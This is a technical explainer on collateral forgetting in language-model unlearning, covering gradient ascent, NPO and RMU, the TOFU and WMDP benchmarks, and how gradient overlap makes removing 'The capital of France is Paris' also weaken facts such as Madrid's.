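# Collateral Forgetting in Machine Unlearning: How Removing One Fact Affects Other Facts and Other Languages

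## What unlearning a fact means and when forgetting counts as collateral

Machine unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that the model no longer produces chosen information. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Many facts depend on the same weights, so a change aimed at one fact can damage others. Collateral forgetting is the part of that damage that would not have occurred if the model had never been trained on the unwanted material.

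Machine unlearning uses two sets of examples. The forget set contains what the model should forget, and the retain set contains examples on which it should behave as before.

Much of the demand for machine unlearning comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for their personal data to be erased, and in February 2026 the European Data Protection Board called this one of the most frequently exercised rights in the law. Engineers can delete a row from a database, but a language model has no such row to delete. In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad describe machine unlearning as an emerging tool for practitioners who have to comply with the GDPR and its Californian counterpart.

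AI developers also worry about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that refusal training leaves such knowledge available to anyone who gets around the refusal, whereas a model that has lost the knowledge cannot reveal it. But hazardous knowledge is closely related to useful knowledge. When they unlearned biological and cyber hazards from Zephyr-7B, a small open model, its average on a general knowledge exam fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its scores in virology and computer security fell steeply. The lost material included introductory knowledge that a nurse or a network administrator might well need.

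### How a model completes "The capital of France is"

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" most of the probability.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (12 in the early model GPT-2 small, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) module, which works on each position separately. In its simplest form, the MLP module multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. An activation is the vector that enters a module at a given token.

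Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced the capital-city example through several models, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Attention heads in the middle and later layers carry "France" to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. A deep MLP then adds a component that turns the vector at that position toward "Paris". Lv and colleagues compare this to a computer function, get_capital(X), where X is France.

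On that picture, Spain should pass through the same function, and Agarwal (2026) gives fairly direct evidence that the model represents "capital of" separately from any particular capital. *Relation Before Entity* swapped last-position vectors between prompts. When a vector from a prompt about the language of France was placed in the middle layers of a run on the capital of France, the model usually answered "French". A vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan had almost no effect at that depth and produced "Tokyo" only in late layers. In the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, the relation took effect from layer 10 and the particular answer from layer 20. So for about ten layers, the position that will produce the answer is set to name a capital, but which capital is not yet fixed.

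Similarly, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that MLP modules raise the scores of many capitals at once, whichever country the prompt names. For a prompt about the capital of England, the two tokens they raised most were Budapest and Oslo. Other weights are more specific. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simplified example in which one unit of an MLP module responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, another represents "in San Francisco", and a single large weight connects them. Recalling Paris presumably uses some weights that matter mainly for France and others that are used for every country.

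### Lowering the probability of "Paris"

Training needs a number for how badly the model predicted, and that number is the loss. For a one-token answer it is

ℓ = −log p(Paris | The capital of France is).

The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. For each weight, the gradient gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which makes the right answer more likely by moving each weight W a small step against its gradient, W ← W − η ∂ℓ/∂W, where η sets the step size.

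Backpropagation computes these gradients from the loss back through the layers. At each module it obtains an output gradient, the direction in which the module's output would have to move to change the loss. The activation and the output gradient together determine the weight gradient, the direction in which the module's weight matrix would change for that one example.

Gradient ascent is the most direct way to unlearn. It flips the sign of the gradient descent update: W ← W + η ∂ℓ/∂W. This raises the loss on "Paris" and lowers its probability. Researchers commonly compute the loss on the answer tokens alone, so that the update targets only the probability of the answer given the question.

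This recipe doesn't specify how "Paris" should become less likely. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, list some of the options. The model could lose the fact about France, the meaning of "capital", or the regularity that an answer follows the word "is". Any of these raises the loss, but the last two would harm much more than the model's knowledge of France.

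Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. The push on the answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the answer. In ordinary training the push shrinks as the model learns the answer, but under ascent it grows as p falls, from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.99 when p is 0.01, and it stays near 1 long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, in which performance on everything else drops to zero and the model writes gibberish.

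### Methods and test sets

Most other common methods are designed to restrain gradient ascent or replace it. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, so the model trains on the answers it should keep as it unlearns the others. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a general technique that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For unlearning, researchers make some version of "I don't know" the preferred answer and the true answer the rejected one.

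Zhang and colleagues introduced negative preference optimization (NPO), which drops the preferred answer from DPO and keeps only the rejected one. NPO multiplies each gradient-ascent step by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability and β is a positive setting. The factor equals 1 at the start and shrinks toward 0 as the answer disappears, which greatly slows the collapse. When β is close to 0, the factor stays near 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

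Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from Li and colleagues, targets the model's internal vectors rather than its answer probabilities. At one chosen layer, it trains the vectors for hazardous text toward a fixed random direction, scaled up to make them hard for later layers to use. It also penalises any change in that layer's vectors for ordinary text.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is one of two commonly used test sets. It contains 20 questions and answers, written by GPT-4, about each of 200 invented authors. Experimenters train a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors do not exist, the experimenters know that the model learned about them only from this training. They then question the model about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world in general to see how far any damage reaches.

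WMDP, the test set from Li and colleagues, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. Here the model picks up the knowledge in pretraining, when it reads a large part of the web, and an unlearning method has to locate it wherever it is stored in the model. The forget set is usually a collection of relevant papers and documents, and the retain set is often plain Wikipedia text. WMDP, NPO and RMU all remain in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, tests a new method on WMDP and compares it with NPO and RMU.

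### A model that never saw the forget set

Suppose a developer deletes the forget set from the training data and trains a fresh model on the rest. Zhang and colleagues define the goal of unlearning by this imaginary model: the unlearned model should behave as the retrained one would. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, apply the same reference to everything nobody meant to remove. They work with image classifiers, but the definition carries over. For an example q outside the forget set, collateral forgetting is the amount by which unlearning leaves the model worse than retraining would have:

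(loss of the unlearned model on q) − (loss of the retrained model on q).

The more obvious comparison, with the original model, can overstate collateral forgetting. If the forget set contains every document that names the capital of France, a model retrained without those documents might also give worse answers about where the French president lives, since many of them would have mentioned it. That loss results from deleting the data, so it should not be blamed on the unlearning method. The retrained model would still name Madrid as the capital of Spain, because its remaining training data would cover Spain. If the unlearned model can no longer do so, the unlearning method caused that loss.

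The reference model, retrained without the forget set, depends directly on which documents are removed and only indirectly on which fact. Deleting one sentence about Paris from a web-sized training set will not stop the retrained model from naming the capital of France. Maini and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they ask what it would even mean to forget a former US president or a global pop star. For a fact as common as the Paris one, "retrained without the forget set" makes sense only if the forget set includes all the text that states or reveals the fact.

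*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining from scratch as the most principled way to remove information, but too expensive for modern language models. TOFU avoids this problem by teaching the model about invented authors in a short extra round of training, which anyone can repeat without the authors to be forgotten. Nobody has a retrained model for WMDP, so researchers use the original model as the reference instead. This seems reasonable for facts like the Madrid one, because retraining would not have changed them. It is less reliable for introductory virology, because a model may well have learned some of it from the papers in the forget set.

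Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, deliberately avoid TOFU. They worry that knowledge freshly inserted for an experiment may behave differently from knowledge acquired in pretraining, and make unlearning look harder to reverse than it is. So far, researchers can have a proper reference model, as with TOFU, or natural knowledge, but rarely both.

### A paraphrase, a translation and Madrid

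Suppose someone makes a model unlearn the English sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and then tests it on other sentences. The aim of the unlearning determines which of those sentences the model should also have forgotten.

| Test sentence | Aim: remove the fact in every language | Aim: remove it in English only |
|---|---|---|
| France's capital is Paris | forget | forget |
| La capitale de la France est Paris | forget | keep |
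| The capital of Spain is Madrid | keep | keep |

In either case, the forgetting should extend to paraphrases. A model that fails on one wording of a question but answers another correctly still retains the fact, which would satisfy neither a person who asked for erasure nor a developer worried about weapons.

Fact-level unlearning means removing a single fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, while keeping similar facts, such as that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Losing the Madrid fact too is never wanted, and it is the standard example of collateral forgetting. This is a real risk because Sondej and Yang measured an 84% overlap between the weight updates for the two facts. Maini and colleagues similarly distinguish forgetting everything about a person, which TOFU requires, from forgetting only the answer to one question about that person. Removing only the Paris fact is the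 narrower kind of task, which TOFU does not cover.

People can reasonably want unlearning to remove a fact's translations or to leave them intact. Someone who has asked for the erasure of a home address will not be content if the model still gives it in Russian, and Xiang and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit that gap. To study it, they translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, then unlearned an author in one language and asked about the same author in another. But a developer in a licence dispute over a German encyclopedia might want to remove what the model learned from it in German and would have no reason to remove the same facts in English. A model retrained without the encyclopedia would still have the English versions, so losing them would be collateral by the retraining standard.

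Language-level unlearning treats each language as a separate target. A developer can remove the Paris fact in English and leave it intact in French, or remove it from every language, one at a time.

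## Why one gradient step changes other facts

Gradient ascent on "The capital of France is Paris" changes weights that the model also uses for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". For a small enough step, the two facts' weight gradients determine how much the step degrades the model's recall of the Madrid fact.

### The effect on Madrid relative to the effect on Paris

Call the Paris fact A and the Madrid fact B, and write G_A and G_B for their weight gradients, with all the model's weights listed in one long vector. Gradient ascent on A moves the weights from W to W + ηG_A. To first order, meaning that the step is small enough to treat the loss as a straight line,

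change in B's loss ≈ η (G_A · G_B).

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A weight adds to the total if changing it moves both losses in the same direction, and subtracts from it if the losses move in opposite directions. If the total is positive, unlearning Paris makes Madrid less likely too.

Setting B = A gives the effect on the Paris fact itself, η|G_A|², where |G_A| is the length, or norm, of the gradient. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) uses this expansion to show a weakness of gradient ascent: the effect is always positive, but it is almost zero when the gradient is small, as it is for a fact the model is nearly certain of. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses the same inner product, with the opposite sign, to measure how much each example in ordinary training helped on a test example.

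Dividing the two effects gives the damage to B as a share of the intended damage to A:

(change in B's loss) / (change in A's loss) ≈ cos(G_A, G_B) × |G_B| / |G_A|.

The gradient overlap between two facts is the cosine between their gradients. From the overlap of 0.84 between the Paris and Madrid facts, Sondej and Yang concluded that unlearning Paris unlearns Madrid "84% as strongly". Sondej and colleagues clarified in a later paper that the figure comes from a single forward and backward pass, with no unlearning. Even for one tiny step, Madrid is unlearned 84% as strongly only if the two gradients have the same length.

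| Length of B's gradient | Rise in B's loss as a share of A's, at an overlap of 0.84 |
|---|---|
| half of A's | 42% |
| equal to A's | 84% |
| twice A's | 168% |

The two gradients probably differ in length, because the push of 1 − p on the answer's score shrinks as p, the model's probability for that answer, rises. Suppose the model gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and Madrid 0.9. The pushes are then 0.4 and 0.1, so with everything else equal, Madrid's gradient is a quarter as long as Paris's. A step that unlearns Paris would then raise the loss on Madrid only 21% as much as the loss on Paris, instead of 84%. Although the overlap is the same in both directions, a step that unlearns Madrid would raise the loss on Paris more than three times as much as the loss on Madrid.

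### Activations and output gradients

The overlap depends on two things, the activation entering a weight matrix and the gradient at its output. A weight matrix W in an MLP module turns an activation a into the output Wa, and backpropagation computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The weight in row i and column j multiplies the j-th number of a and adds the result to the i-th number of Wa, so its gradient is gᵢaⱼ. The gradient of the whole matrix is therefore the outer product of g and a.

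A sentence has several tokens, and each contributes a grid of its own:

G = Σₜ gₜ ⊗ aₜ,

where ⊗ is the outer product and t runs over the tokens. Sondej and colleagues use this form, and note that most tokens have output gradients near zero, so a few tokens supply most of the update.

Now suppose only one token matters in each fact. After a step on A, the matrix adds something new to B's output, namely η(a_A · a_B) g_A. In other words, the step has taught the module to produce A's output gradient, and the module does this for B as well, to the extent that B's activation resembles A's. The addition raises B's loss to the extent that g_A points the same way as g_B. Multiplying the two gives

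G_A · G_B = (a_A · a_B)(g_A · g_B),

and after dividing by the lengths,

gradient overlap = (cosine of the activations) × (cosine of the output gradients).

This saves a great deal of memory because the full gradients don't have to be built to compare them, which is why *Data Shapley in One Training Run* uses it. With several tokens, the inner product becomes a sum over every pair of tokens, one from each sentence, and the model's total also sums over all its weight matrices. The overlap of two whole sentences is therefore no longer a single product of two cosines, but for any term in the sum to be large, its two tokens still need both similar activations and similar output gradients.

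Two sentences about capitals can be expected to have similar activations, but it is less obvious why their output gradients should be similar, since one has to lower the probability of "Paris" and the other that of "Madrid". According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the inner product of two tokens' gradients at the end of the network is approximately the inner product of their final vectors times the inner product of their output errors. An output error is a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, minus the model's predicted probabilities.

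Two facts with different answers can interfere through the wrong answers they have in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives Paris 60% and the word "a" 40% after the prompt about France, and Madrid 60% and "a" 40% after the prompt about Spain. The output errors are +0.4 on Paris and −0.4 on "a" for the first prompt, and +0.4 on Madrid and −0.4 on "a" for the second. Their cosine is 0.5, entirely because of the shared error on "a". Unlearning Paris raises the score of "a", and if the prompt about Spain produces a similar final vector, the score of "a" rises there too and takes probability from Madrid.

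### An example with four coordinates

Real activations have thousands of coordinates. The following invented ones have four.

| | Activation | Output gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fact A | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 0) |
| Fact B | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1, 0) |

We can think of the first coordinate as "this is a question about a capital", the second as France and the third as Spain. The activations have an inner product of 9 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 9/10 = 0.9. The output gradients have an inner product of 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. The gradient overlap is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

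The overlap between the two facts' gradients comes entirely from the first coordinate. The matrix has 16 weights, and fact A's gradient is nonzero on four of them, with values 6, 2, 3 and 1. Fact B's gradient has the same four values, but only the 6 falls on the same weight, which connects the first input coordinate to the first output coordinate. That weight contributes 6 × 6 = 36 to the inner product, and the other 15 contribute nothing. Each gradient has a squared length of 50, so a step of size 0.01 raises A's loss by about 0.50 and B's by about 0.36. B is affected 72% as strongly as A, which matches the cosine similarity of 0.72 because the gradients are equally long. Without the first coordinate, the overlap would be zero, and methods that filter shared directions out of the update are based on this idea.

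A small overlap between the gradients of different facts can do a lot of damage when the forget set is large. Suppose a developer unlearns 100 facts in one step, all with equally long gradients, and every pair overlaps by 0.1. Each forgotten fact receives 1 unit of damage from its own gradient and 9.9 from the other 99, for a total of 10.9. A fact outside the forget set that also overlaps by 0.1 with each of them receives 10 units, or 92% as much. The part that the gradients share adds up across all the forgotten facts, while the parts specific to each fact do not, so the shared part makes up most of the step as the forget set grows.

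### Similar activations in unrelated sentences

The large first coordinate in the example imitates real models, whose vectors often point in similar directions. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), Ethayarajh reported that even randomly chosen words tend to have vectors with high cosine similarity. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann compared random pairs of hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, using text in ten languages. In six representative models, the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.86 for BLOOM-560M to 0.99 for Qwen3-8B.

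A large component common to all the vectors would explain this. Write each vector as m + d, where m is the average of all of them and d is what is particular to one. If the d parts all have the same length and are at right angles to m and to each other, the cosine of any two vectors is

|m|² / (|m|² + |d|²).

With |m| = 3 and |d| = 1, as in the example, this is 0.9. To reach 0.99, the common part has to be about ten times as long as the particular part. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that removing the common part, by subtracting the average from a cloud of points, lowers the average cosine of random pairs from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The common part can also be concentrated in very few coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) split the cosine into one contribution per coordinate and found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominated the similarity of any two tokens.

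Some models don't show this pattern, at least by some measures. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last hidden states of different prompts and found average cosines of about 0.8 in a Pythia model but only about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model. Sondej and Yang made their measurements on a small Llama model. If its vectors behave similarly, the near-identical activations they saw for the capitals of France and Spain probably come more from what those two prompts have in common than from a component present in all text. The comparison is rough, though, because models usually rescale a hidden state before it enters an MLP module, which can change the cosine.

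A raw cosine needs a baseline. In Ethayarajh's example, a word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. That would mean context hardly affects the word's vectors if two random words had a much lower cosine, but it means context affects them a great deal if two random words have a cosine of 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average for random words. For gradient overlap, the natural baseline is the overlap between unrelated facts, which Sondej and Yang put at around 8%, so an overlap of 84% is far above it.

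The low baseline also shows that similar activations are not enough to produce a large overlap. If two facts' activations have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but their output gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.1, the overlap is about 0.1. Sondej and Yang found that the output gradients varied more from fact to fact than the activations did.

### Many steps, Adam and curvature

The first-order result describes one small step from the original weights, but unlearning usually takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and the gradients change along the way. As Madrid's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the push on its score grows from 0.1 to 0.5. Later steps can therefore do much more damage to a fact that was barely affected at first, even if its overlap with the Paris fact stays the same.

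Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, tracked the inner product through a whole run. They used gradient ascent to unlearn 5% of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-2-7B in about 60 steps, and computed the product at each step for the forget set and for everything else. The predicted effect of one step on the forget set, before multiplying by the step size, grew from near zero to about 350,000. The predicted damage to other text grew in a similar way, to a similar scale. Most of the harm occurred between steps 20 and 40, and most of it came from the earlier layers. Measuring the overlap only before the first step would have missed nearly all of this growth.

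Wang and colleagues attribute the growth to a factor of 1/p, which appears because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. This can only be part of the explanation, because the gradient of p also contains a factor of p. The two cancel and leave a factor of 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. The rest of the growth presumably occurs because the network's scores become more sensitive to its weights as the damage accumulates. Their remedy is to multiply each token's term by a power of p, so that the update fades as the model forgets. This seems to work, making the harm to other text much smaller relative to the forgetting. They describe it as a form of early stopping.

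The damage to other facts also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most language-model training uses Adam, which keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. As a result, weights with small gradients move almost as far as weights with large ones. On Adam's first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, η. In the four-coordinate example, A's loss would then rise by η(6 + 2 + 3 + 1) = 12η and B's by 6η, so the damage to B would be 50% of the damage to A instead of 72%. In a real network, Adam could also raise this percentage if the two facts share many weights with small gradients.

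Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, estimated how much each training example contributed to a model's performance by retraining on random subsets of the data, once with plain gradient descent and once with Adam. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.06, so the choice of optimizer can make a large difference in ordinary training. This matters when comparing unlearning methods, because Sondej and colleagues ran their own method with plain gradient steps and its five competitors with a version of Adam. The plain overlap therefore describes a step of their method better than a step of its competitors.

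Finally, the loss is not a straight line. The next term in the expansion is

½ η² G_Aᵀ H_B G_A,

where H_B, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of B's loss and describes how it curves. This term shrinks with the square of the step size, so it is negligible for tiny steps and can dominate for large ones. It also makes the facts in a batch interact. To first order their effects on B simply add up, but the second-order formula in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* multiplies each example's gradient by the Hessian and by the sum of all the gradients in the batch.

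### Damage near the forgotten point

Dolgova and Stich avoid the small-step approximation by studying models simple enough to solve exactly, and compare each result with retraining. Their first model is linear regression, which predicts a number as the inner product of an example's features x with the weights θ. The model has a single output, so the output gradient is a single number and only the similarity of the features determines which examples are harmed.

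They delete one training point, x_f, by gradient ascent on its squared error. Each step multiplies the error on that point by 1 + 2η|x_f|². The same step shifts the prediction for any other point x_q by 2η(x_q · x_f) times the current error on x_f. Adding up T steps, they find that the expected loss on a retained point exceeds that of the retrained model by about

σ² (x_q · x_f)² c, where c = [((1 + 2η|x_f|²)ᵀ − 1) / |x_f|²]².

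The exponent T is the number of steps, σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, and c is the same for every retained point. Deleting one point from a large dataset hardly changes the retrained model, so nearly all of this excess is collateral forgetting. A retained point with a cosine of 0.9 to the forgotten one has nine times as much collateral forgetting as a point of the same length with a cosine of 0.3. The number of steps matters even more. If each step increases the error on x_f by 10%, fifty steps multiply it by 117.

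The inner product is squared here, unlike in the first-order result, because the model's prediction on a retained point is as likely to be too high as too low. A small shift in the prediction therefore helps about as often as it hurts, and the first-order effects cancel on average, leaving the curvature term. Because of the squaring, a negative inner product does as much harm as a positive one. Language models may well differ, because nearly all the overlaps that Sondej and Yang measured between facts were positive, which leaves little to cancel.

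Their second model is logistic regression, which sorts examples into two classes. It gives each example a score, with 0 meaning an even chance of either class. To unlearn, they replace the labels of the forgotten examples with coin flips and keep training. The model has at least as many weights as examples, so it can fit them all. Leaving aside a general shrinkage of the weights, the change in a retained example's score depends on its projection onto the forgotten examples, that is, the part of its features that some combination of theirs can reproduce. With one forgotten example, the score of the retained one changes by

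(x_q · x_f) / |x_f|² × (change in the forgotten example's score).

If this ratio is 0.9 and the coin flips bring the forgotten score down from 4 to 0, the retained score falls by 3.6.

An obvious remedy is to train on the retained data at the same time, as gradient difference does. Dolgova and Stich prove that in their model this fully protects the retained training examples, provided that training includes all of them and runs to convergence. New examples do not get the same protection. Suppose the retrained model would give a retained example a score of 4, a forgotten one 3.2, and a new example halfway between them 3.6. Training on the retained data holds the first score at 4, the coin flips pull the second to 0, and the new example ends up at 2. The retained data fix the model's behaviour only in the directions they cover, so unlearning still changes the score of a new example that lies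 partly in the forgotten direction. If the same holds for facts in a language model, a retain set that mentions Madrid might protect Madrid but not Lisbon.

### Tests on images

Dolgova and Stich tested these predictions on image classifiers, which are far from linear but much simpler than a language model recalling a fact. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they made a classifier forget the digit 9. Whether they used gradient ascent or random labels, the digits whose internal representations were closest to those of the 9s lost the most accuracy compared with retraining.

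In a stricter test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, half of the training images of couches were removed and the other half kept. After good unlearning, the network should still recognise the couches that were kept. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a 56-layer network, averaged over five runs. Influence unlearning uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how retraining would have changed the weights.

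| Method | Forgotten couches | Kept couches | New couches | All kept images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 99.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 98.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 99.6 |
| Random labels | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 94.6 |
| Local teacher | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 99.4 |

After gradient ascent to forget half of the couch images, the model was slightly less accurate on the couches it was supposed to keep than on those it was supposed to forget. It had unlearned couches in general. This is barely visible in the average accuracy over all kept images, which fell by only 1.3 points. Removing 90% of the couches instead reduced accuracy on the kept ones to 32.4%, compared with 98.8% after retraining.

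The random-label result fits the theory less well. The random-label model was as accurate on new couches as the retrained model, although the theory suggests that unseen examples near the forget set should be vulnerable. But it still recognised 73.2% of the couches it was meant to forget, far more than the retrained model did, so it may not have forgotten enough for the damage to show.

Dolgova and Stich also ran a test close to the first-order calculation. They took one gradient-ascent step on the forgotten images, grouped the retained images by similarity to the forget set, and measured how much accuracy each group lost. The most similar images lost a disproportionate amount. The test therefore identified the examples at risk after a single step, without comparison to a retrained model.

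The local teacher in the table is their own remedy. It replaces the random targets for the forgotten images with the predictions of a small network trained on the 1,000 retained images most similar to them. These predictions imitate how a retrained model would classify a couch it had never seen. Using similar images was essential. When they trained the small network on randomly chosen retained images instead, the unlearned model recognised only 20.0% of the forgotten couches, compared with 47.4% for a retrained model.

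## Gradient overlap between English facts of the same and of different relations

Sondej and Yang made 29 comparisons with the target fact "The capital of France is Paris", including the one that found an 84% overlap with the Madrid fact. Four of the comparisons are with translations. The other 25 are with English sentences, some about capitals and some about quite different things, such as what salt contains. These 25 give a first idea of how much the overlap between two facts depends on whether they share a relation type, which is the kind of link a fact states, such as "capital of" or "contains".

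### One forward and one backward pass

Sondej and Yang used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model with about a billion weights. They computed the negated cross-entropy on the answer "Paris", which is the ordinary loss with its sign flipped, so descending it is the same as gradient ascent on the ordinary loss. They ran backpropagation once to get the weight gradient, but did not update the weights. They did the same for each of the other sentences and took the cosine between its gradient and the one for Paris.

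In June 2025, slightly before the 84% figure, Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025), in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, wrote that unlearning the Paris fact also unlearned "The capital of Italy is Rome" about 75% as strongly. They added in a footnote that the effect seemed a bit stronger for countries closer to France, with some exceptions, and that it reached only correct statements. For instance, "The capital of Italy is Paris" was unaffected. They guessed that the model was mostly forgetting what the English word "capital" means, or how to understand it in this context.

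Sondej and Yang published the larger set of comparisons in September 2025, with Spain in place of Italy as the main example. They called the cosine "disruption" and wrote that unlearning Paris "accidentally unlearns" Madrid. In *RepSelect* (2026), Sondej and colleagues renamed this measurement gradient overlap. The new term is more accurate, because only tests on unlearned models can show whether the facts with the highest overlap are the ones lost.

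### The English results

The table gives the overlap of each English sentence with the Paris fact, as Sondej and Yang reported it.

| Kind of sentence | Overlap with "The capital of France is Paris" |
|---|---|
| Real capitals | Spain, Madrid 84%; China, Beijing 84%; Ukraine, Kyiv 64% |
| Capitals in fiction | Skyrim, Solitude 37%; Rohan, Edoras 19% |
| False capitals | Spain, Beijing 19%; Ukraine, Paris 1%; France, Madrid −5%; China, Kyiv −24% |
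| Other descriptions completed by a name | The largest planet is Jupiter 32%; The author of 1984 is George Orwell 29% |
| "Contains" | Water, hydrogen 10%; salt, sodium 10%; diamond, carbon 8%; air, oxygen 7% |
| Nationality | Napoleon was French 12%; Napoleon is French 10%; Mozart was Austrian 6%; Mozart is Austrian 4% |
| Deeds | Marie Curie discovered radium 6%; Prometheus stole fire 6% |
| Value | Gold is valuable 10%; Gold was valuable 8% |
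| Typical but not a fact | The library is quiet −1%; The library was quiet −2% |

The overlap averages 77% for the three real capitals and 8% for the twelve sentences about contents, nationality, deeds and value, so it is roughly ten times as large within the "capital of" relation as outside it.

Even 8% is far more than chance, since two random directions in a space of a billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00003 in size. Sondej and colleagues likewise interpret the "contains" facts as evidence that different relation types share some structure, but much less than sentences with the same template do.

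Small overlaps still add up over a large forget set. Sondej and Yang estimate that unlearning 100 facts could affect an unrelated fact by about 800% in total, although they expect the real figure to be lower. How serious this is depends on the forget set. If it consists of 100 capitals that overlap by 80% with each other, and all the gradients are equally long, a single step does 80.2 units of damage to each forgotten capital, 80 to a capital outside the forget set, and 8 to the unrelated fact.

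Sondej and Yang conclude from the four false capitals that unlearning does not disrupt wrong facts. This is true on average, since the mean overlap is −2%, but the overlaps range from −24% to 19%. "The capital of Spain is Beijing" has a higher overlap than any of the twelve sentences about contents, nationality, deeds and value.

They also suggest that awkward wording lowers the overlap. "Was" suits Napoleon and Mozart better than "is", and "is" suits gold better than "was". In all three pairs, the more natural tense has the higher overlap, but only by 2 points. The two library sentences, which are equally natural, differ by 1 point. Establishing an effect this small would take many more pairs.

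### Activations and output gradients side by side

Next to each percentage, Sondej and Yang drew two coloured strips, one for the activation and one for the output gradient. Each strip shows 40 coordinates at an MLP module in a middle layer, with positive values in green and negative ones in red. The activations come from the last token before the answer, where the model predicts the answer.

The activation strips look very similar across facts, and the output-gradient strips somewhat less so. For some facts the patterns are nearly identical, which Sondej and colleagues take as a sign that most of the representation is shared across facts. But the strips are only an illustration, since they cover 40 of the thousands of coordinates in one module, and the papers don't report separate cosines for activations and output gradients.

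The percentages provide a rough check. For a single token and a single weight matrix, the overlap is the product of two cosines, one between the input activations and one between the output gradients. An overlap of 84% would require both cosines to be at least 0.84, so the output gradients for Madrid would also have to be very similar.

"The capital of France is Madrid" separates the effects of activations and output gradients more cleanly. It has the same prompt as the target, so the activations that lead to the prediction are identical and only the output gradients can differ. The overlap is −5% despite the identical activations, because the output gradients are almost unrelated.

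A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose again that the model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "a" a probability of 40% after the prompt about France. The output error for the answer "Paris" is +0.4 on "Paris" and −0.4 on "a". For the answer "Madrid", it is +1 on "Madrid", −0.6 on "Paris" and −0.4 on "a". The two errors have opposite signs on "Paris" and the same sign on "a", so these contributions to their dot product largely cancel, and the cosine is −0.11.

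### Why the capitals overlap so much

All the English sentences with an overlap above 40% contain the word "capital", follow the pattern "The … of … is", and end with the name of a city. Any of these features could explain the high overlap, so separating their effects requires sentences that have some of them but not others.

The shared word "capital" cannot by itself explain the overlap between facts about capitals. Sentences about fictional capitals also contain the word, but their overlaps are only 37% and 19%. The sentences about Jupiter and Orwell don't contain it, yet their overlaps are about 30%.

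Those two sentences suggest that the template matters somewhat. Both describe something and then name it, as the Paris sentence does, and their overlap is well above the 8% typical of other facts. The words "the" and "is" seem to matter less. "The library is quiet" contains both but has an overlap of −1%, while the "contains" facts have neither and still reach 7–10%.

Sondej and Yang also compared the Madrid fact with a paraphrase of the Paris fact, "France's capital is Paris". In one weight matrix, the effect of the Paris update on Madrid was 58% of its effect on the paraphrase. The update therefore affected the same fact in a different template more than it affected another country's capital in the original template. The 58% is relative to a paraphrase and comes from a single matrix, so it is not comparable with the 84%.

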